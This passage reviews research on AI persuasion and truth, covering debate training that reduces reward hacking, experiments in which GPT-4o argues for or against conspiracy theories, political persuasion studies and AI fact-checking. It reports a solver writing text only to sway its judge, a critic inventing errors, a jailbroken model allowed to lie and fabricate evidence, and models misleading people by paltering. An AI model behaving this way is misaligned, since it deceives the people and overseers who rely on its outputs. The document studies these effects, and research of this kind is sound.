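The strongest evidence on reward hacking comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

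In the baseline, a solver called Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. Her reward was the share of votes in her favor. In the debates, a critic called Bob wrote a short reply to her solution before the judge voted, and his reward was the remaining share of the votes. The same model played both parts and learned from both.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. Well before training ended, nearly all her solutions contained text that was there only to influence the judge's verdict. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak.

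Alice's peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. It was 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The 2-point improvement is small, and the paper's estimate that debate almost certainly has the higher peak is overconfident because it treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent. The accuracy that lasts as training continues matters more than the peak, because a company without an answer key could not see when accuracy had peaked and would not know when to stop training.

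Kenton and colleagues also ran an experiment that trained on only a fifth of the problems. What Alice learned about convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematics she learned, which may explain why reward hacking is so hard to avoid. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Persuasion that exploits such weaknesses would be symmetric, working as well for false answers as for true ones.

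An extra round brought no advantage with the normal judge, but rebuttals did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable when Alice could answer Bob, less reliable when she could not, and least reliable without Bob.

### A judge that rejected right answers

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less favorable result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct answers so harshly that the judge rejected more and more of them.

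| | Kenton and colleagues | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard, with much left to learn | Easier, and mostly within the model's ability from the start |
| Length of critiques | At most 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to several hundred words |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
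| Judge's reliability | Held steady for much longer than without a critic | Fell sharply |

The results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, the solver did better with a critic than without one when the judge was weak, and the critic learned to attack right answers as well as wrong ones. In early trials without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic overwhelm the judge. They think debate training probably leads to this unless the rules restrict the players. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

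Without the limit, the solver's accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's trials, while the other team's solver kept improving even as its judge got worse. A solver can still learn from a judge who rejects most right answers, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even more often. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers are still rewarded four times as often. But if the critic wins almost every time, the solver has nothing left to learn from. This may have happened at Google DeepMind, but neither experiment tested it directly, and the other team's published curves come from a single training run per method.

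The two teams' critics did not have to agree with the solver when it was right. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree without penalty. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward for attacking them, and late in training he rarely conceded. With the weakened judge, he often invented errors. Carefully designed rewards may not be enough to prevent such problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou carefully matched their rewards to the theory of prover-estimator debate, but they still describe their trial as a study of incentive misalignment.

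In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, they would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's honesty matters only if it affects Alice's.

This makes debate more promising as a way to train an AI than as something for people to read. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was. He got better at this only slowly, even though the same model learned in a separate test to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well.

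## Experiments: one AI arguing for a true or a false claim

In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies about COVID-19, a single AI misled people about as much as it helped them, but those sessions served mainly as a comparison for debate. Other researchers have studied single AIs directly by having the same model argue for true claims and for false ones, then measuring how far it shifts people's beliefs in each direction.

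### A chatbot that argued only against conspiracy theories

Much of the hope that AI persuasion might favor truth comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Psychologists had often treated conspiracy theories as the standard example of beliefs that evidence cannot change. The three researchers built DebunkBot, a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, to answer each believer's own reasons. For example, people who think the US government staged the attacks of September 11, 2001 often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. DebunkBot replied that this is true, but that the heat can still weaken steel by more than half, which is enough to bring down a tower.

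A conversation of about eight minutes with a chatbot weakened belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, according to *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovenian version of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's article about their study. Roughly a quarter of the participants no longer believed the theory, and two months later their doubts were just as strong. A control group talked with the same chatbot about something unrelated, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في مواجهة نظريات المؤامرة*, so the change did not come just from chatting with an AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave the study its award for the year's outstanding paper.

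But DebunkBot only argued against conspiracy theories, so the study measured *a*, the shift toward the truth, but not *b*, the shift away from it. An AI that was equally good at spreading conspiracy theories would have produced the same result. A later test of DebunkBot also did not measure *b*. It involved 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, one group talked with DebunkBot, one received a fact sheet and one had an unrelated chat.

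Google DeepMind's 2024 "web of lies" evaluation tested whether chatbots could talk people into wrong answers to factual questions. The models tested are now several generations old.

### The same model on both sides

In a preprint released in January 2026, Costello, Pennycook, Rand and five others reported three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 went on to exchange up to ten messages with an AI, which argued either for or against the theory. They then rated their confidence again.

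The experiments differed in the AI's safeguards. One used a *jailbroken* version of GPT-4o, which the research organization FAR.AI had retrained so that it rarely refused a request. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Another used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's usual safeguards. The last also used the standard model, but with instructions to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments.

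| Version of GPT-4o | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory (*a*) | Rise when it argued for the theory (*b*) | Truth advantage | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 12.1 | 13.7 | −1.6 | 53% |
| Standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 | 48% |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 11.2 | 4.8 | +6.4 | 30% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o worked about equally well for true and false claims. Neither of the first two differences is statistically significant, and the samples were large enough to make a big truth advantage unlikely. The margins of error allow for an advantage of up to roughly 1 point with the jailbroken model and 4 points with the standard one. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the jailbroken one.

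Participants also preferred the AI that promoted the theories. With the jailbroken model, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theories) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the AI had argued for the conspiracy. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the one that promoted conspiracy theories. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so they may simply have found an AI that agreed more pleasant to talk to.

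Conspiracy theories are an imperfect stand-in for false claims because some are true. If one theory in ten were true, the AI would be arguing for a falsehood in a tenth of the conversations counted as arguing for the truth, and for the truth in a tenth of the others. The measured truth advantage would then be 80% of the real one, an error that could hide a small advantage but not a large one.

There was also no control group that talked about something else. If just thinking about a theory for ten minutes raised belief in it by 1 point, that would add 1 point to *b* and subtract 1 from *a*, so the real truth advantage would be 2 points higher than the table shows. Because every participant was undecided, the results may not apply to people who already know about the subject or have strong beliefs about it.

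### An instruction to use only accurate arguments

With the accuracy instruction, arguments against the theories were about as effective as before, but the effect of arguments for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.8. Part of this drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory but did not really do it. Often it began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it set out accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

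In the other 85%, belief must have risen by about 8 points, since 0.85 × 8.1 − 0.15 × 14.4 is about 4.8. A little under half of the instruction's effect came from refusals, and the rest from weaker arguments. The arguments seem to have been about a third less persuasive than the standard model's, since 8 points is 67% of 11.9. Costello and colleagues describe this as a 67% reduction, but 67% seems to be the share that remained. When the researchers compared only theories that the AI was willing to argue both for and against, the truth advantage was 3.2 points, which was barely significant (*p* = 0.038).

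Costello and colleagues used another AI with web search to score the accuracy of 95,705 claims from the three experiments on a scale of 0 to 100. The standard model's claims averaged 89 when it argued against a theory and 77 when it argued for one. With the accuracy instruction, the averages were 91 and 90. GPT-4o could evidently identify which of its claims were doubtful, and it stopped making most of them when instructed to be accurate.

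It could still mislead people by paltering. An AI promoting a conspiracy theory about September 11 could say that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel and leave out that heat weakens steel. A fact-checker looking only at that sentence would have to mark it correct. The AI would be choosing which facts people see, much as the prosecutor chose which tests to order.

Much of the persuasion may have come from paltering, even when the AI was free to lie. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, the jailbroken model raised belief by 13.4 points, almost the same as its overall average of 13.7. Lies may still have added to the effect, since the AI may have lied less about theories that had more true facts in their favor. But the similar averages suggest that the accuracy instruction did more than remove false statements. It may also have led GPT-4o to include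 the context that makes a suspicious fact look innocent.

The instruction was one paragraph in the *system prompt*, the text an operator gives a model before a conversation starts, so an operator who wants to mislead people can leave it out. Costello and colleagues present it as a demonstration that developers can give truth an advantage, not as protection against a determined propagandist. It would make a tool favor truth for everyone only if the developer built it in and nobody else could remove it.

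### Very large shifts and corrections

The average shifts were equal, but the sizes of individual shifts differed. With the jailbroken model, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Small shifts were more common among people who heard the case for the theory. The AI persuaded many people that a conspiracy theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number that it was almost certainly wrong.

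If people act on a belief only when they are nearly sure of it, these large shifts could matter more than the averages, and truth would have an advantage in changing what people do. The evidence for this is tentative, because Costello and colleagues looked for the pattern only after seeing the data. The group that heard the case against also started at 55 on average, which gave it slightly more room for a large fall than a similar group would have for a large rise.

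After each conversation in which the AI argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them. A second AI, which could read the whole conversation, then corrected the false claims in it. Belief fell by 17.7 points with the jailbroken model and by 14.6 with the standard model, which left it a few points below its starting level.

These corrections came within minutes, came from people the participants had reason to trust, and addressed exactly what the AI had said, all of which are rare outside a laboratory. Most people whom a chatbot misleads never find out. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the counterarguments from the effect of being told about the deception.

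### A quiz with money at stake

Participants in the experiments above lost nothing by believing a falsehood. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for each successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

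Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. This looks like an enormous truth advantage, but most of it is an illusion. People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time, so a persuader with no influence at all would have appeared to succeed with 70% of true answers and 30% of false ones. The fair comparison is with the accuracy of people who had no persuader:

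| Persuader | Accuracy alone | When it argued for right answers | When it argued for wrong answers | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) | 55% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) | 50% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) | 68% |

By this measure, both AI models did more harm when they were wrong than good when they were right, while the two effects were about equal for the paid humans. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for a right or a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that part of its lead could be due to words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". A persuader can use such words just as easily for a wrong answer.

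The results in the table also depend on how many answers each side could change. Since 70% of answers were right to begin with, a truthful persuader could correct only the other 30%, while a deceptive one could make 70% wrong. If nobody moved away from the persuader's answer, Claude corrected 41% (12.2/29.8) of the answers that would have been wrong and changed 22% (15.1/70.2) of those that would have been right to wrong ones. For DeepSeek, the figures are 34% and 23%. As in the COVID-19 consultancies, the AI persuaded a larger share of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but fewer people disagreed with it in that case.

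### How sure people were beforehand

Whether an AI has an advantage when it tells the truth also depends on how confident its listeners are. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say when it would reach half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, although many people are tempted to say day 5. Participants answered 30 such questions and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that was instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

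In people's first conversations in the first two experiments, when the AI disagreed with them, it won them over 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the gap was smaller across all four experiments (82% versus 60%). For the last conversation in the first two experiments, they chose questions that people had been unsure about, and the gap disappeared. In the first experiment, the AI did slightly better in that conversation with wrong answers (82%) than with right ones (76%), though this difference could easily be chance.

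Jones and colleagues then combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments and estimated how often the AI would succeed at different levels of confidence:

| Person's confidence in their own answer | AI succeeds when it is right | AI succeeds when it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confidence made people harder for the AI to persuade, but much more so when they were right than when they were wrong. Someone who is sure of a correct answer often knows why it is correct and can use that knowledge to test what the AI says, whereas someone who is sure of a wrong answer may be unable to counter a good explanation. This difference matters because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

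The advantage seems to come from the argument rather than the answer itself. In the third experiment, some people saw only the AI's answer, with no reasons. When nobody told participants the right answers, a bare answer changed people's minds slightly more often when it was wrong (32%) than when it was right (25%). In full conversations, the AI succeeded 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. So people learned something from an explanation, as long as they had some knowledge to compare it with.

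Some of the truth advantage came from the AI's concessions. GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in the first three experiments, sometimes admitted that the person was right. Across all four experiments, the AI conceded in 8% of conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it had to defend a right one. On the sourdough question, it conceded more than half the time, perhaps because the arithmetic is easy to check. Without the concessions, the overall truth advantage was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), but the effect of people's confidence remained.

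This source of asymmetry could disappear as models get better at following instructions. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. In the last conversation, it succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for right answers and 63% when arguing for wrong ones, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). Human persuaders in the same experiment did clearly better with right answers (65%) than with wrong ones (33%), although the data are not enough to establish that their advantage was larger than GPT-5's.

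The results for human persuaders also help show whether true claims are more persuasive because they are true or because the speaker believes them. Carro and colleagues had found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions. Overall, the human persuaders succeeded about as often whether they defended the answer they had originally given (50%) or argued against it (48%). They did worst when they had to defend a wrong answer after originally choosing the right one, succeeding only 26% of the time. People may find it hard to argue well for something they know to be false. An AI usually gets questions like these right, so the experiments can't show whether it argues better for what is true or for what it has learned to treat as true.

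These results help explain why Costello and colleagues found so little truth advantage. They accepted only undecided people, who are the least able to tell a good argument from a bad one. The two studies are not fully comparable, because Costello and colleagues' participants rated a conspiracy theory on a scale where 50 meant complete uncertainty, while Jones and colleagues' participants first chose an answer and then said how sure they were of it. But in both studies, the AI was almost equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little basis for judging them.

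### Learning which AI to trust

People might also protect themselves by noticing that an AI is often wrong and ignoring it. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the AI right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the third experiment, the AI then argued against the correct answer that each person had been most sure of. The table shows how often it talked them out of that answer.

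| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted an AI that had been wrong every time at least as much as one that had been right every time (the difference between 38% and 48% is not significant). With feedback, they learned to ignore the AI that was always wrong, but an AI with a good record could deceive them more easily. Two thirds gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of.

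Feedback therefore changes how much people listen to each AI, but it doesn't give an AI's true claims an advantage over its false ones. This still improves beliefs if AIs that were wrong in the past tend to be wrong in the future, because people will listen less to AIs that argue for true claims less often. It doesn't help against an AI that earns trust with accurate answers and then lies about something important.

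Even with feedback, people who were unsure of their own answers were slow to stop listening to the AI. In the first experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time in the last conversation, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They could not tell whether it had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them.

Liu and colleagues' quiz takers grew more skeptical during the quiz. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate for right answers did not fall significantly. People who had stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader in a similar way made no significant difference.

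The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' questions were easier. People who took that quiz alone were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 49% for the initial answers in Jones and colleagues' first two experiments. People who know the answer to a question can see when the AI is wrong about it, and this can make them more careful about questions they can't answer, even without feedback. But Jones and colleagues found no such learning without feedback, even though people had answered some of the questions correctly and with great confidence.

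### Advice on unfamiliar questions

People often turn to chatbots because they don't know the answer, and they may never find out whether the advice was right. Someone who asks which of two pension plans is better could wait thirty years for the result and still not be sure how the other plan would have turned out. Such a person lacks both the knowledge and the feedback that helped participants in these experiments.

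People are also likely to trust an AI from the start. In the first conversations of Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human persuaders. A good record raised GPT-5's success only slightly, so people mostly began with high trust and lost it when they learned of mistakes. They had no money at stake, and the experimenters introduced the AI neutrally as "an advisor", which may have made participants more willing to follow it.

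For questions like the pension plan, protection has to come mainly from limits on what the AI will argue. Costello and colleagues' accuracy instruction worked even though the audience was undecided and could not check the answer. But it relied on GPT-4o correctly identifying false claims. An AI that had learned a popular mistake would still argue for it while following the same instruction.

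## Experiments: what making AI more persuasive does to its accuracy

A political campaign may leave out an instruction to be accurate because it cares more about how many minds its AI changes. This would matter less if the methods that make an AI more persuasive also made it more accurate, because competition for influence would then favor accurate AI. Several large experiments on politics bear on this question because they measure the accuracy of the claims an AI makes for a political position. They can't measure a truth advantage, since a position such as support for a tax increase is neither true nor false.

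### What made chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), ran three experiments with adults in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that argued for an assigned side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this total counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part.

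One AI model extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and another, which could search the web, scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

They compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. Two were using a larger model and *post-training*, which is further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. They also trained a *reward model* to predict which replies would change people's minds. For each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. Finally, they gave the chatbots different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or present facts and evidence.

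| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training, with the same post-training | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| Post-training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Reward model, with openly available models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
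| Instruction to present facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

The instruction to present facts worked better than any other. Conversations had an average effect of 10.6 points with that instruction, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model about the listener's views and background added only 0.4 points, although many people had feared this would make AI especially manipulative.

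According to the paper's summary, the methods that increased persuasiveness also systematically decreased accuracy. This is true of the last three rows of the table, but larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when their post-training was the same. Training on persuasive conversations made models more accurate without making them significantly more persuasive. So accuracy doesn't have to fall as persuasiveness rises, but it did fall when developers or users pushed a given model to persuade, as a campaign would.

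The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such an AI would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. It would make 22.5 factual claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. A listener would hear roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 in the average conversation.

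### Whether the facts do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that models persuade by packing a conversation with information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when instructed to present facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, they can conclude that the instruction to present facts caused more persuasion, more claims and, in the most persuasive models, lower accuracy. The extra claims may not have caused the extra persuasion, since an instruction to present facts may also make a chatbot write at greater length or sound more expert. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight instructions the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to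 0.99.

It is also unclear whether the inaccurate claims helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive (an estimated change of −0.7 points, not significant). But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades.

The researchers also compared all the experimental conditions and found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasion beyond increasing the total number of claims. In the third experiment, an extra accurate claim was associated with a rise of 0.31 points in persuasion, and an extra inaccurate claim with almost none (0.01). This could mean that an accurate claim persuades more than an inaccurate one, but the comparison mixes models that differ in many other ways, and only two of the four such analyses found a significant penalty for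 inaccuracy.

The researchers lean toward the view that inaccuracy is a byproduct. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, 2025). A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of those it learned well and continue with ones it learned poorly or invents. If so, a developer could remove many of the false claims without making the model much less persuasive.

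### Elections in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table shows how much more often participants said they would vote for a candidate if their AI had argued for that candidate rather than the opponent. It also shows how much less accurate the AI's claims were, on a scale of 0 to 100, when it argued for the second candidate in each pair rather than the first.

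| Election | Effect on intended votes (percentage points) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris +3.1, Trump +2.2 | 22.5 points |
| Canada | Carney +8.4, Poilievre +9.8 | About 2 points |
| Poland | Trzaskowski +9.5, Nawrocki +6.3 | About 6 points |

In each country, the AI was less accurate when it supported the candidate further to the right. The gap also appeared when Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening messages for the US experiment, with claims for Trump scoring 49 points lower on average. In the actual conversations, the gap was largest at the start, at about 35 points, and fell to about 9 by the fourth message as the case for Trump became more accurate. But an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic substances found no significant difference in accuracy between the two sides.

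In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai say that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models are told to stay truthful. The models may have learned fewer accurate arguments for one side, or repeated false claims that were common among that side's supporters. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

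The AI's effectiveness for Trump and for Harris differed by less than one percentage point, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. If listeners had noticed the inaccuracies, the AI should have been much less effective for Trump. The comparison is rough, because the candidates also differed in how many voters were open to them, but it gives no sign that inaccuracy made the AI less persuasive. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

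These experiments test more directly whether facts matter, because some of the chatbots in Canada and Poland had instructions not to use any. In Canada, the instruction reduced the gain in votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, measured from before the conversation to after it. The effect on votes for Carney did not change significantly, and neither did the effects on votes in Poland. Removing the facts did not make the AI more accurate, and in Canada its accuracy fell by almost 5 points. The instruction changed more than the use of facts, since these chatbots also answered fewer objections in advance.

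### How reliable the accuracy scores are

All of these accuracy figures depend on AI fact-checkers, which both teams compared with people. Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professionals to check 198 messages. Their average accuracy scores correlated with the AI's at 0.84, where 1 would be perfect, and the counts of factual claims correlated at 0.87.

All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to cover the full range of accuracy. That tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would, because most ordinary messages score high. A correlation also can't show whether the checker is too strict or too lenient with everything. The comparisons between methods are therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 81% accurate claims. But those comparisons could also be wrong if a model that gives many facts cites obscure figures that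 are true but hard to find online.

Lin and colleagues tested a checker made by Perplexity on 207 news articles that professionals had already rated. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the professionals' average, higher than the 0.62 between individual professionals. It did very well on the 114 articles the professionals agreed on, and less well on the other 93. But whole news articles differ from a chatbot's arguments, and this test used a different version of the checker from the one that scored the US conversations.

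To look for political bias, they also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans whether they agreed with the checker's verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements. On average, people agreed with every verdict. But they saw the verdicts before giving their opinions, so the checker may have persuaded some of them. A stricter test would have asked them to judge the statements first.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

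If a chatbot persuades by supplying many facts, it should have an advantage over people, who type much more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

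On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved listeners by 8.3 points and the AI moved them by 12.9. The AI also moved listeners 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, listeners could give away part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked with the AI gave Save the Children 14.7 pence more than those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Most of the AI's effect on political opinions faded, with 1.9 of the 12.9 points remaining five to ten months later.

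The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but these debaters did not become significantly more persuasive. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' speed and limited its replies to about the same length as theirs, its lead over these debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

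This is good evidence that the AI needed its speed and length to win. The evidence that factual claims were the reason is weaker, because the limits reduced everything the AI could say, not just its factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI while making only about five, judging by the increase that the paper reports.

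The paper measured accuracy with automated fact-checks. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only accurate claims had persuaded people, the second figure should have been higher. Listeners were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These are correlations, because the researchers did not deliberately vary accuracy. But they come from much newer models than the 2025 results, and they show no sign that inaccuracy made persuaders less persuasive.

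### Why volume alone does not favor truth

If listeners accept whatever they hear, making more claims helps an AI equally whether it argues for a true conclusion or a false one. Suppose that an AI makes 40 claims whichever side it is on, and that each claim a listener accepts moves their belief by 0.3 points. Suppose also that 10% of its claims are false when it argues for a true conclusion and 40% when it argues for a false one. A listener who checks nothing moves 12 points in either case, so *a* and *b* are equal, even though the case for the false conclusion contains four times as many false claims.

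Suppose the listener has time to check four claims chosen at random and ignores any that turn out to be false. On average, this removes 0.4 claims from the case for the true conclusion and 1.6 from the case for the false one.

| Claims made | *a* | *b* | Truth advantage | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.52 | 0.36 | 47% |
| 40 | 11.88 | 11.52 | 0.36 | 49% |

In general, the truth advantage is *sk*(*f*ᵦ − *f*ₐ), where *s* is the number of points each claim is worth, *k* is the number of claims the listener checks, and *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ are the shares of false claims in the cases for the true and false conclusions, respectively. This advantage doesn't depend on how many claims the AI makes, so an AI that makes four times as many has about four times the persuasive power but no more truth advantage, unless the listener also checks more.

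A listener who rejected the whole case after finding one false claim would do better. The AI would then pass all four checks 64% of the time when arguing for the true conclusion and 12% of the time when arguing for the false one. With 40 claims, *a* would be 7.7 points and *b* only 1.4. A few random checks can therefore be enough even against an AI that makes many claims, if the listener does them and treats a falsehood as a reason to distrust the rest. They would not help against paltering, since every claim would pass.

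People can mistake false claims for facts, which is the main problem with the hopeful idea that an AI that persuades with facts must favor the truth. In Khan and colleagues' debates, more persuasive AI systems did lead to better verdicts, but a program marked the real quotations and an opponent could answer false arguments. Listeners in the political experiments had neither safeguard, and they responded to claims that merely sounded factual.

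Part of the hopeful idea still holds. Larger models were more accurate as well as more persuasive, and fabrication brought no measurable benefit, so an honest persuader may lose little persuasiveness by avoiding falsehoods. Similarly, when Costello and colleagues instructed their AI to be accurate, its case against conspiracy theories remained about as persuasive as before. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of their AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less. Whether people hear more falsehoods when AI takes over political persuasion will depend on which models campaigns choose and how honest the human persuaders would have been.

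## Experiments: AI fact-checks and links to sources

People in the political experiments mostly accepted claims that sounded factual, whether or not they were accurate. An AI fact-checker could check such claims for readers, and a link to a source could let them check for themselves. The measures used for persuasion also apply to a fact-checker, where *q* is the share of its verdicts that are right, *a* is how far a right verdict moves readers toward the truth, and *b* is how far a wrong verdict moves them away from it.

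### The steps of an AI fact-check

An AI fact-check usually has four steps:

1. Pick out a claim that evidence could show to be true or false.
2. Search for sources about it.
3. Compare the claim with what the sources say.
4. Give a verdict, such as true, false or unsure, with reasons.

True and false claims can fare differently at each step, beginning with what people choose to check. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) cite figures that only 11% of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, and 29% of those by the website Snopes reach a verdict of true or mostly true. An AI that searches these archives is therefore more likely to find a refutation of a false claim than a confirmation of a true one.

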